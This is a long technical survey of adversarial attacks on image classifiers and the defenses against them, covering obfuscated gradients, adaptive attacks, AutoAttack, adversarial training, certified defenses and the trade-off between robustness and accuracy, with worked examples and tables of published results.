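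An attacker can in principle backpropagate through the whole search, but the gradient is then a product with one factor for each step. Over 200 steps, factors of 0.9 would shrink the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, and factors of 1.1 would multiply it by about 190 million. Samangouei and colleagues tried this attack with no limit on the size of the change, and it fooled their strongest model less than 5% of the time.

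Reparameterization avoids the search. The attacker looks for a suitable *z* rather than for suitable pixels, by minimizing

$$\|G(z)-x\|_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, ℓ is low when the classifier gets the generated image wrong, and *c* sets the balance between them. Since *G*(*z*) is already an image the generator can produce, a perfect search would return it unchanged, so the gradient has to pass through the generator only once. Athalye and colleagues used this method to find an adversarial example for every image they tried, with changes about 1.46 times as large as those needed to fool an undefended network.

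But that attack defeats only an idealized Defense-GAN. The real search is imperfect and shifts the image slightly, which was enough to make the adversarial examples fail. A BPDA attack that treated the search as if it returned its input succeeded against the actual defense 45% of the time. BPDA also cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a different kind of generative model, from a reported 46% to 9%. So reparameterization has much less experimental support than BPDA and EOT.

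### Nine defenses from one conference

These attacks were part of a case study of defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Athalye and colleagues attacked all nine accepted defenses that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof, staying within the limits each defense's developers had chosen. The nine include a detection method that its developers had not offered as a complete defense. The table gives the accuracy that remained under attack, measured without any adversarial training the developers had added on top.

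| Defense | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Limit | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (detector) | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 5% |
| Input transformations | Shattered | ImageNet | 0.005, L2 per pixel | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% (before the erratum) |
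| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0.031, L-infinity | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 0.005, L2 per pixel | 55% |
| PGD adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.031, L-infinity | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None found | CIFAR-10 | 0.015, L-infinity | 15% |

Seven of the nine defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues count six of these as completely broken and Defense-GAN as partly broken. They could not push accuracy under attack below the claimed level for the two defenses that used adversarial training, although the claimed accuracy for the cascade version was only 16%.

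Athalye and colleagues beat the detector without optimizing against it. The detector measures how far an image lies from its nearest neighbours inside the network. Gradient descent can't reliably lower this distance because the neighbours change as the image changes, so the researchers attacked only the classifier, continuing until it was highly confident in the wrong answer. The detector passed 97% of the resulting images as harmless, compared with 98% of unaltered ones. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner had already beaten ten proposed detectors by optimizing against the statistic each one measured.

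### Warning signs, and why their absence proves little

The nine papers contained clues that their evaluations had gone wrong. Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masked gradients:

- A one-step attack works better than an iterative one. The iterative attack is probably stuck.
- Black-box attacks work better than white-box attacks, although a white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
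- An attack with no limit on the size of the change doesn't succeed every time, as it should.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger limit doesn't make the attack more successful.

Thermometer encoding had done worse against a black-box attack than against a white-box one, a sign that the white-box attack was weak. Images computed on a separate network lowered the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while its developers' white-box attack lowered it only to 80%. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) detected a weak attack by removing the limit on how much it could change each image. An iterative gradient attack that could set every pixel to any value still left one ballot classifier with 16% accuracy, so the researchers improved the attack rather than credit the classifier.

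When a later randomized defense showed none of the five signs on the list, its developers concluded that its robustness was real. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) gave a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection, which combines adversarial training with random noise on the network's weights and learns how much noise to add, shows none of the signs. On 100 classes of ImageNet at a limit of 4/255, an adversarially trained network without noise kept 50.94% accuracy against ten-step PGD, and one with noise kept 60.60%. When Popovic and colleagues averaged 25 gradients per step, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, about six points below that of the network without noise.

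Every other version of the method they tested also did worse than the plain network under this attack. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but warn that even the longer list may miss some cases. Athalye and colleagues had also written that the signs might not cover every case. Finding one of the signs is good evidence that an evaluation is faulty, but their absence is only weak evidence that it is sound.

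### Thirteen defenses whose developers knew better

By 2020, nearly every new defense came with an adaptive attack by its own developers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defenses from recent major conferences. Almost all thirteen had been evaluated with such an attack, but the team got around every one. They picked the defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they reported every defense they had initially selected.

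The adaptive attacks needed no new techniques. One defense, which trained several networks to disagree about the less likely classes, had a reported accuracy of 48.4% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 0.01. Tripling the attack's step size cut this to 26%. Running 250 steps instead of ten cut it to 10%, and making three attempts per image cut it to 7%. The remaining images fell to a different type of attack, which starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves towards the original.

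**k-Winners-Take-All** masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps a fixed share of the largest values, 10% in the version tested, and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values are among the largest, so the output jumps. The loss surface therefore has many small plateaus, and a gradient describes only the plateau where it was computed. When Tramèr and colleagues ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly and the attack found adversarial examples seemingly by chance.

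The developers had tested black-box attacks only by transferring images from a separately trained copy, an often weak method. Tramèr and colleagues instead estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 random perturbations, spread widely enough to cover many plateaus, and needed only 100 steps based on these estimates to break the defense. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, accuracy under attack fell from a reported 13.1% to 0% with ordinary training. With adversarial training it fell from 50.0% to 0.16%, so adding the defense had removed the protection that adversarial training gives by itself.

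**The Odds are Odd**, named after its paper, tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise. The defense measures how far the classifier's score for the top class exceeds its score for each other class, then adds noise to the image and measures again. If any of these leads shrinks by more than a threshold on average, it rejects the image. Suppose the lead on an ordinary photograph drops from 10 to 9 under noise. PGD maximizes confidence, so it may produce a lead of 40 that drops to 15. An attack that makes the smallest possible change stops just past the decision boundary, with a lead of 0.1, and noise moves the image back across it, so that the original class leads by 5. The lead shrinks by 1 for the photograph, 25 for PGD and 5.1 for the minimal change, so a threshold of 3 would catch both attacks.

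The developers had used EOT to make PGD's images withstand noise, but this helped the attack only a little because it still aimed for abnormally high confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead used PGD to make the classifier's scores on the attacked image match its scores on an unaltered photograph from another class, so that the top score had an ordinary lead. The attacked images always fooled the classifier, and the defense caught only 17% of them, compared with a reported detection rate of 71.4%. When Tramèr and colleagues also averaged the scores over the noise, the defense caught none, even though it rejects some unaltered images.

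Both defenses had survived attacks that used the right tools but had the wrong objective or worked over the wrong distance. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defenses. Some of the circumvented defenses still kept some accuracy under attack. The accuracy of one, which blends each image with others before classifying it, fell from about 57% to 43.9%, roughly what the underlying network achieves without the defense. Another, which deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, kept about 15% accuracy, and its underlying network was slightly robust on its own.

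### AutoAttack

Few research groups have time to design a new attack for every defense they read about. Croce and Hein (2020) therefore proposed AutoAttack, a minimum test that runs without tuning, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the network withstands all of them.

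Two of the four use Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that chooses its own step size. It starts with a step of twice the limit and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best image so far. The search gradually shifts from exploring the whole allowed set to refining one promising image.

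One copy of Auto-PGD maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss. This fails on very confident networks, because the gradient shrinks as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Take three classes with scores of 5, 3 and 1, where the first is correct and has a probability of about 0.87. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the answer, but it moves the probability so close to 1 that a computer using standard precision rounds the gradient to zero. The other copy of Auto-PGD uses the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

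$$-\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

Here $z_y$ is the score of the correct class, and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. The example gives −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 both before and after the multiplication. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss that targets one wrong class at a time, for up to nine classes.

The third component, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, instead of the highest loss within a fixed limit. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It makes up to 5,000 queries, trying random changes and using the resulting scores to keep the ones that help.

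Croce and Hein's results show why the attacks have to differ. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under each attack, with perturbations limited to about 8/255, for k-Winners-Take-All and for defenses by Atzmon and colleagues (2019), Chan and colleagues (2020) and Pang and colleagues (2020).

| Defense | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
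| k-Winners-Take-All | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Chan | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% | 15.5% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |

FAB left k-Winners-Take-All at its clean accuracy of 79.28%, while the gradient-free Square Attack lowered accuracy the most. The order was reversed for Chan and colleagues' defense. Attacks with similar average success may also fool the model on different images. If two attacks fool opposite halves of the images, each gives a robust accuracy of 50% when the true figure is 0%.

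Croce and Hein retested 49 deterministic models with AutoAttack and measured lower accuracy than published for all but one. For that model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had run PGD from 180 starting points. Thirteen models lost more than ten points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The largest drop was on MNIST, from 64.25% to 0%. Croce and Hein also ran nine tests on randomized models, averaging 20 gradients per step, and accuracy fell by more than ten points in seven of them. Most of the models that held up best used some form of adversarial training.

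AutoAttack's figures are also upper bounds on robust accuracy. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (Liu, Peng and Tang, 2022) uses a program to assemble the ensemble, repeatedly adding the attack and number of steps that fool the most additional images per step of computation. The resulting ensembles were run on 45 leading defenses on RobustBench, and they reduced 29 of them below their lowest previously known accuracy. A custom attack can lower accuracy much further. AutoAttack left a version of k-Winners-Take-All with 18.50% accuracy, while Tramèr and colleagues' attack left the adversarially trained version they tested with 0.16%. Passing AutoAttack is therefore a reasonable condition for taking a defense seriously, but it doesn't replace testing with an attack designed for that defense.

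### What a failed attack can show

One successful attack disproves the claim that a network is robust on a given image. Anyone can check the attack by measuring the change to the image and running the network on the result, however the attacker found it. Failed attacks can't prove robustness, no matter how many there are, because each rules out only the altered images it tried. A hundred steps of PGD try only about a hundred.

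One of the thirteen defenses used adversarially trained detectors, and Tramèr and colleagues could reduce its accuracy only to 11% in one form and 37% in another. They thought these figures were close to the defense's true robustness because it was simple and had no obvious way of masking gradients, and because doubling the number of steps and trying ten starting points lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. That judgement is sensible, but a new attack could still prove it wrong.

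*Keep It Real* (2025) reports a similar case among defenses that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. One compression model showed gradient masking and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Models that produce more realistic reconstructions lost little accuracy under attack. The true gradient gave the strongest or nearly the strongest attack on them, as one would expect without masking. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, however, an approximate gradient sometimes did better, so there may be some masking at larger perturbations.

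*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) presents a defense against attackers who can only submit images and read the scores. The defense alters those scores in a consistent way so that they point the attacker in the wrong direction. It held up against expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages away random noise but not a consistent error, and against one other adaptive attack. Its developers ran both tests themselves, as had the developers of most of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues examined.

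## Why adversarial training held up, and where it fails

The claim that survived was modest. Mądry and colleagues reported that their CIFAR-10 network kept about 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried, so they already had adversarial examples for more than half of the test images. Athalye and colleagues later reported 47% for the method, and AutoAttack gave 44%. These figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different attacks and more than one trained copy of the network.

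### The record of one network

A public contest gives a cleaner comparison. In July 2017, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues released the code and architecture of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network for their contest, *cifar10 challenge* (2017), but kept its weights secret. They also published a cryptographic hash of the weights file so anyone could later check that the file was unchanged. While the weights were secret, the lowest accuracy on the contest's ranking was 63.39%, from one of the organizers' own initial entries. In December 2017, they released the weights and began ranking white-box attacks.

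The released network has a clean accuracy of 87.14%. The table gives its accuracy under successive attacks with changes of up to 8/255. The distributionally adversarial attack optimizes over distributions of altered images. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) presents MultiTargeted, which runs PGD separately towards each wrong class.

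| Year | Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 20-step PGD | 47.04% |
| 2018 | 20-step PGD from ten starting points | 45.21% |
| 2018 | Distributionally adversarial attack | 44.71% |
| 2019 | MultiTargeted | 44.03% |
| 2020 | AutoAttack | 44.04% |

The total decline is three percentage points, or about 300 of the 10,000 test images. Repeating the original attack from ten starting points accounted for more than half of it. RobustBench still listed 44.04% as the network's best known figure in April 2026.

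The network in the original paper kept 45.8% accuracy against 20-step PGD, while the released one kept 47.04%, so two trained copies can differ by over a percentage point under the same kind of attack. The 47% from Athalye and colleagues is rounded and uses a limit of 0.031, slightly below 8/255. It agrees with the first row of the table.

The MNIST network has a similar record. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy from 89.62% to 88.50%, and MultiTargeted left it at 88.36%. Gowal and colleagues reduced it to 88.21% with ordinary PGD after tuning the attack's settings, so the old attack did as well as the new ones on this network.

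### How strong the training attack has to be

Adversarial training may have held up because it lowers the loss on attacked images, which is close to what a robustness test measures. Most of the defenses that failed relied on something else to stop the attacker, such as cleaning the image or adding noise.

But the match is not enough by itself, since some networks collapse during FGSM training. Thermometer encoding also lost most of its reported robustness under BPDA, even with adversarial training added. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak training attack, which gave the network no chance to adapt to a stronger one. In both cases, training lowered a loss that was far below the true worst case.

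PGD comes closer to the worst case, and Gowal and colleagues explain some of what it misses. Suppose an image belongs to class 0, and an attacker can raise or lower a single input. Raising it increases class 1's score relative to class 0's, but never enough for class 1 to win within the allowed range. Lowering it lets class 2 win. PGD with an untargeted loss pursues whichever wrong class scores higher at its starting point. If each wrong class leads on half of the allowed range, one run from a random start succeeds half the time, and two runs succeed 75% of the time. MultiTargeted uses one run for each wrong class, so it always succeeds in this example.

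They repeated this on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. Whenever an adversarial example existed, two MultiTargeted runs found one, while two ordinary PGD runs found one 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes was reachable, ordinary PGD's success rate fell to 92.39%. Robust classifiers tend to have few reachable wrong classes, so this weakness matters more for them.

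The same thing seems to happen on real networks. On the released CIFAR-10 network, Croce and Hein measured 46.03% accuracy under Auto-PGD with the untargeted DLR loss and 44.28% with the version that targets nine classes in turn. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) reports that switching between loss functions during a PGD run lowered the accuracy of one quickly trained CIFAR-10 network from 46.62% to 44.50%. Both changes improve the search, but each lowers measured accuracy by only about two points.

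A strong attack seems to matter more for testing than for training. Wong and colleagues' single-step network, which used a random start, had a reported robust accuracy of 46.06%, and AutoAttack lowered it by 2.85 points to 43.21%. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with seven-step PGD lost 3.00 points, and two other methods designed to reduce the computation needed for adversarial training lost 3.15 and 4.72. So training with a weak attack can produce robustness that holds against stronger ones, as long as the network doesn't learn to defeat only the attack used in training.

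### Usable gradients

Another explanation is that if a network's gradients are informative, an ordinary attack gives a roughly correct estimate of its robustness from the start, so later attacks lower that estimate only slightly.

The attacks on the released CIFAR-10 network rank in the order expected when gradients are informative. FGSM leaves 55.55% accuracy and 20-step PGD leaves 47.04%, so more steps help. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, leaves 53.10%, compared with 44.75% for Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss. Adversarial images computed on a separately trained network leave over 63%. Athalye and colleagues note that Mądry and colleagues had already run all the tests for masked gradients.

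The evidence for the MNIST network is less clear. Square Attack left 88.56% accuracy, two points lower than the best gradient-based attack in AutoAttack, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. The network's threshold filters are probably the cause, since they give many pixels a zero gradient. Square Attack left the lowest or joint lowest accuracy on all nine MNIST networks that Croce and Hein tested. The masking on Mądry and colleagues' network must be mild, because its measured accuracy fell by only about a point, but its gradients are less useful for finding attacks than those of the CIFAR-10 network.

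Gradients are most useful when the loss is close to linear around each image. If *g* is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image and the loss is exactly linear within the allowed set, then

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

One signed step reaches this maximum, ignoring the limits on pixel values. Training on the worst case then amounts to ordinary training plus a penalty on the size of the gradient, and the network can lower the penalty only by becoming less sensitive to its input. If the loss is curved, the gradient can be tiny at the image while the loss is high nearby. The gap between a network's accuracy under FGSM and under PGD therefore roughly measures curvature. It is 8.5 points for the released CIFAR-10 network and about 95 points for the collapsed FGSM network.

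Some developers have encouraged local linearity directly. Qin and colleagues (2019) did so in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2019) penalized curvature. Croce and Hein tested these networks too:

| Network | Published | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Qin, local linearization | 52.81% | 52.84% |
| Moosavi-Dezfooli, curvature penalty, wide network | 41.4% | 38.50% |
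| Moosavi-Dezfooli, curvature penalty, smaller network | 36.3% | 33.70% |

All three kept most of their measured robustness. Thermometer encoding was designed for the opposite purpose, to break the linearity of neural networks, and it made adversarial training weaker.

This reasonably supports the idea that local linearity makes a robustness score reliable, though it comes from a handful of networks. Qin and colleagues had also tested theirs unusually hard, with PGD from 180 starting points. Linearity doesn't make a network robust, since small changes to many inputs can still move a linear classifier's score a long way. The training has to reduce the network's sensitivity, and near-linearity then makes the remaining sensitivity easy to measure.

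### A fixed set of changes and a known label

Attacks in training and testing also search the same set of changes. An L-infinity limit of 8/255 defines that set precisely, so a program can check whether an altered image falls within it, and a new attack can't introduce a kind of change that the limit didn't already allow. Each altered image keeps its original label, so nobody has to label it during training.

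Adversarial training needs the allowed changes to leave an image's correct label the same. If some of them really did turn a frog into a toad, training would teach the network wrong answers on the images that training emphasizes most. The limit on changes also makes the protection narrow, because training never includes an image outside the allowed set. This limit and the assumption about labels can't explain why adversarial training outlasted its rivals, because nearly all of them had the same sort of limit and made the same assumption.

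### Variants that overclaimed

Calling a method adversarial training does not guarantee that its results will last. The table compares Mądry and colleagues' released network with four variants that Croce and Hein tested on CIFAR-10 at 8/255: bilateral adversarial training (Wang and Zhang, 2019), feature scattering (Zhang and Wang, 2019), adversarial interpolation (Zhang and Xu, 2020), and sensible adversarial learning (Kim and Wang, 2020).

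| Method | Clean | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 29.73% | 66.77% | 26.93% |
| Interpolation | 90.25% | 68.7% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 37.29% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Sensible | 91.51% | 57.23% | 56.64% | 35.93% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
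| Mądry | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 53.10% | 44.04% |

All four variants were reported to have better clean *and* robust accuracy than the original method, but under AutoAttack all four were less robust than it. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss roughly reproduced the published figures, but switching to the targeted DLR loss lowered them by 20 to 40 points. On Mądry and colleagues' network, the same switch changed the result by half a point. The variants had evidently become hard to attack through the cross-entropy loss specifically. In the first three rows, Square Attack, which uses no gradients, also beats the cross-entropy attack, so following the standard checklist would have revealed the problem.

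Of the 25 networks in this part of Croce and Hein's study, 16 lost less than six points and nine lost more than eleven, so the failures form a distinct group. At least six of the nine had some form of adversarial training, including a second bilateral network that fell from 58.6% to 29.35%.

This raises a fair worry that adversarial training seems to have held up only because researchers forget the versions that failed. That worry mostly doesn't apply to Mądry and colleagues' network, because they made their claim and fixed its weights before the attacks began, so nobody could have picked it for surviving them. Other groups that trained networks by similar methods also saw modest losses. One network from the *Robustness* software library fell from 53.29% to 49.25%. The evidence therefore supports PGD training and some variants that need less computation, but not every method called adversarial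 training.

Adversarially trained networks with more recent additions have also proved less robust than claimed. Three networks on the RobustBench leaderboard were each built by modifying another network listed there. One adds a neural ODE, a layer that processes its input by solving a differential equation. The other two use MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. "Best known" is the lowest accuracy that RobustBench records under any attack.

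| Addition | Original network, best known | With the addition, AutoAttack | With the addition, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, first network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

In each case, the addition appeared to help under AutoAttack alone, but a more suitable attack brought accuracy below that of the original network. For the neural ODE, the attackers reused adversarial examples computed on the original network. For MeanSparse, they used BPDA. The first MeanSparse gap is only 0.6 points, and the original networks may not have faced equally specialized attacks, so the additions may not have done any harm. But there is no good evidence that they improved robustness. Athalye and colleagues had also found that PixelDefend gave an adversarially trained network no extra protection.

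### Other norms

Athalye and colleagues warn that training only on L-infinity adversarial examples gives limited robustness under other measures of distance. Two linear classifiers with 100 inputs can illustrate why. One gives each input a weight of 0.1, and the other gives a single input a weight of 1 and ignores the rest. Suppose both have a margin of 0.8 on an unaltered image.

The third row of the table uses the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. Each entry is the most that an attacker can subtract from the margin.

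| Limit on the attacker | 100 weights of 0.1 | One weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| L1, 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

Under the L-infinity limit, the attacker can change every input, so the spread-out classifier loses more than its whole margin. Under the L1 limit, the attacker can put the whole change into the one input that matters, so the concentrated classifier fails. Adversarial training against L-infinity changes favours concentrated weights, which in this example are no more robust than spread-out weights to L2 attacks and much less robust to L1 attacks.

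Deep networks don't have to follow this pattern exactly. Mądry and colleagues reported that their MNIST network, trained only on L-infinity changes, also kept good accuracy against L2 changes as large as 4.5. A change of that size could turn 20 pixels from black to white, or shift all 784 pixels by about 0.16 each. They noted that some of the resulting digits could confuse a person. However, they measured this accuracy with PGD, which is less reliable here because of the network's threshold filters, so the result is weak evidence that robustness carries over between norms.

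Developers can train for several norms at once. The method in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* computes a candidate PGD step for each norm and takes whichever raises the loss most. On CIFAR-10, the resulting network kept 47.0% accuracy when the attacker could choose between changes of up to 0.03 in L-infinity, 0.5 in L2 or 12 in L1, compared with 40.6% for earlier methods. This protects against a wider range of changes, but developers still have to specify the norms and their limits in advance.

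### Larger changes and ordinary corruptions

Accuracy falls steadily as the attacker's limit grows, even below the limit used in training. On CIFAR-10, PGD training gives a clean accuracy of about 87%. Athalye and colleagues report accuracy of over 70% at a limit of 0.015 and 47% at 0.031. Nothing in the training objective keeps accuracy from falling further at larger limits.

The MNIST network's sharp drop in accuracy soon after 0.3 is a more extreme case. An attacker who can change pixels by slightly more than the training limit can probably push many of them past the filters' threshold at once. Robust accuracy at one limit is therefore a poor predictor of accuracy at a larger one.

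Many harmless changes to a photograph are also far outside the limit. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range moves most pixel values by about 25 steps, three times the CIFAR-10 limit of 8. Halving the contrast moves a black pixel by about 64. Shifting the image sideways by one pixel can change the values along a sharp black-and-white edge by 255. A person would give the same label each time, but the training objective doesn't bound the loss for any of these changes. An adversarially trained network may handle some corruptions better than an ordinary one and others worse, and its score at 8/255 doesn't show which.

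Adversarial training fails when the input changes that actually occur fall outside the limits its developers chose, and a stronger attack during training can't fix that. Defenses that relied on masked gradients had a different problem, since they failed even within their developers' chosen limits.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense proves that no allowed change can alter the answer on a given image. A common technique, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. For the earlier linear classifier with weights (2, −1), an input of (0.5, 0.2) and a limit of 0.1, the first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The score therefore lies between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. It is always positive, so the answer can't change.

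With more layers, the intervals become too wide. Suppose two units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The true result is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats the two units as independent and allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up through the network, so developers usually have to train it specifically to keep the intervals narrow, which restricts what it can learn.

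The leaderboard shows how much this can cost. RobustBench includes a certified CIFAR-10 network by Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), also at 8/255:

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry, PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% | none listed |
| Zhang, certified training | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.24% |

The certified network's true robust accuracy must lie between 32.24% and 32.64%. PGD training doesn't provide that certainty, but it yields 42 more points of clean accuracy and 11 more points of measured robustness. Some of the difference may come from architecture, since the certified network has only five layers.

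The certified network would be more robust only if a new attack lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network by nearly 12 points. Published attacks have lowered it by only three since 2017, so relying on the measured figure looks reasonable. But a developer who needs a guarantee can't use a figure that depends on nobody finding a better attack.

On MNIST, greater robustness came with little loss of clean accuracy. Croce and Hein found that the most robust network they tested was a certified one, also by Zhang and colleagues. It scored 98.38% on clean images and 93.96% under AutoAttack, compared with 98.53% and 88.50% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Its score under AutoAttack was 2.42 points below the published figure but stayed above the proven lower bound of 93.32%. Both the bound and the AutoAttack scores apply only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel.

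## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and compute

Making a network robust lowers its clean accuracy more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. RobustBench's ordinary network correctly classifies 94.78% of the 10,000 unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. Mądry and colleagues' released network correctly classifies 87.14% of them, and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 44.04%. Newer networks have recovered most of the lost clean accuracy, but only by using far more training images and computation.

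### The gap to ordinary networks

Papers on adversarial training usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones, which hides what is lost in making a network robust. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 networks from four RobustBench leaderboards with ordinary networks. The last column of the table includes only the networks for which Bunzel found an ordinary one with exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images but are divided into 100 classes instead of 10.

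| Leaderboard | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 4.04 points (9 networks) |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity, 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.92 points (41 networks) |
| ImageNet, L-infinity, 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 points (30 networks) |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity, 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 13.96 points (10 networks) |

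These averages are rough. The CIFAR-10 list includes several networks that lost accuracy but have almost no robustness. The averages also depend on which ordinary network is used for comparison. Bunzel gives the CIFAR-10 accuracy of the WideResNet-28-10, a common wide residual network, as 96.0%, but RobustBench's own copy reaches 94.78%.

Bunzel also reports a larger CIFAR-100 gap of 17.47 points, for which he used similar architectures where he found no exact match. That figure looks too high because he compares the most robust network with an ordinary accuracy of 95.34%. This is his CIFAR-10 figure for the substitute architecture, and almost no ordinary network has scored that high on CIFAR-100. The 13.96-point gap in the table is more reliable, though it comes from only ten networks.

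### A problem where the two goals conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) constructs a problem in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy. The label is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label with a probability of, say, 95%, and otherwise has the opposite sign. Many weak features each have a standard deviation of 1 and a mean slightly on the label's side of zero.

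In a simple example, a classifier sees one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and 900 weak features, whose means are 0.1 times the label. Each weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time, but their average has the right sign 99.87% of the time. To maximize clean accuracy, the classifier should therefore use the average and ignore the strong feature. But an attacker who can change each feature by 0.2 can move all the weak means to the wrong side of zero, which reduces that classifier's accuracy to 0.13%. The same attacker can't flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature stays 95% accurate under attack.

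Combining the features doesn't remove the conflict. Among 1,000 unaltered examples, the strong feature disagrees with the average about 50 times, and the average is nearly always right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can make only ten errors, so it must follow the average in at least 40 of those 50 cases, or 80%. The attacker creates the same disagreement in the other 950 examples, where the strong feature is right. The classifier can't tell these from the original 50, so it follows the strong feature in at most 20% of them, which limits its robust accuracy to 19%. In general, if the strong feature is right with probability *p* and the clean error is δ, robust accuracy can't exceed δ*p*/(1 − *p*).

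More training data can't help here, since the limit applies even to a classifier that knows the exact distribution. But the example assumes that the weak features carry information the strong one lacks, and that an attacker can reverse them without changing the true label. Whether both assumptions hold for photographs is an empirical question.

### TRADES

If accuracy and robustness conflict, a developer may want to choose the balance. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) offered a way to do so in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They split robust error into two parts, the images a network gets wrong without an attack and the images it gets right until an allowed change pushes them across the decision boundary. For Mądry and colleagues' network under AutoAttack, these are 12.86% and 43.10% of the test images. The TRADES loss has a term for each part:

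$$L(f(x),y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} D_{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here *f*(*x*) is the network's list of class probabilities and *L* is the cross-entropy loss. The second term, weighted by β, measures how far an attack can move those probabilities, whether or not the original answer was right.

Suppose there are two classes, and one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 on the attacked one. Its cross-entropy is 0.105 and its KL divergence is 0.226. A second network gives 0.7 and 0.65, so its cross-entropy is 0.357 and its KL divergence is 0.006. With β at 1, the total losses are 0.33 and 0.36, so training favours the first network. With β at 6, they are 1.46 and 0.39, so training favours the second, which is less confident on the original image but changes less under attack.

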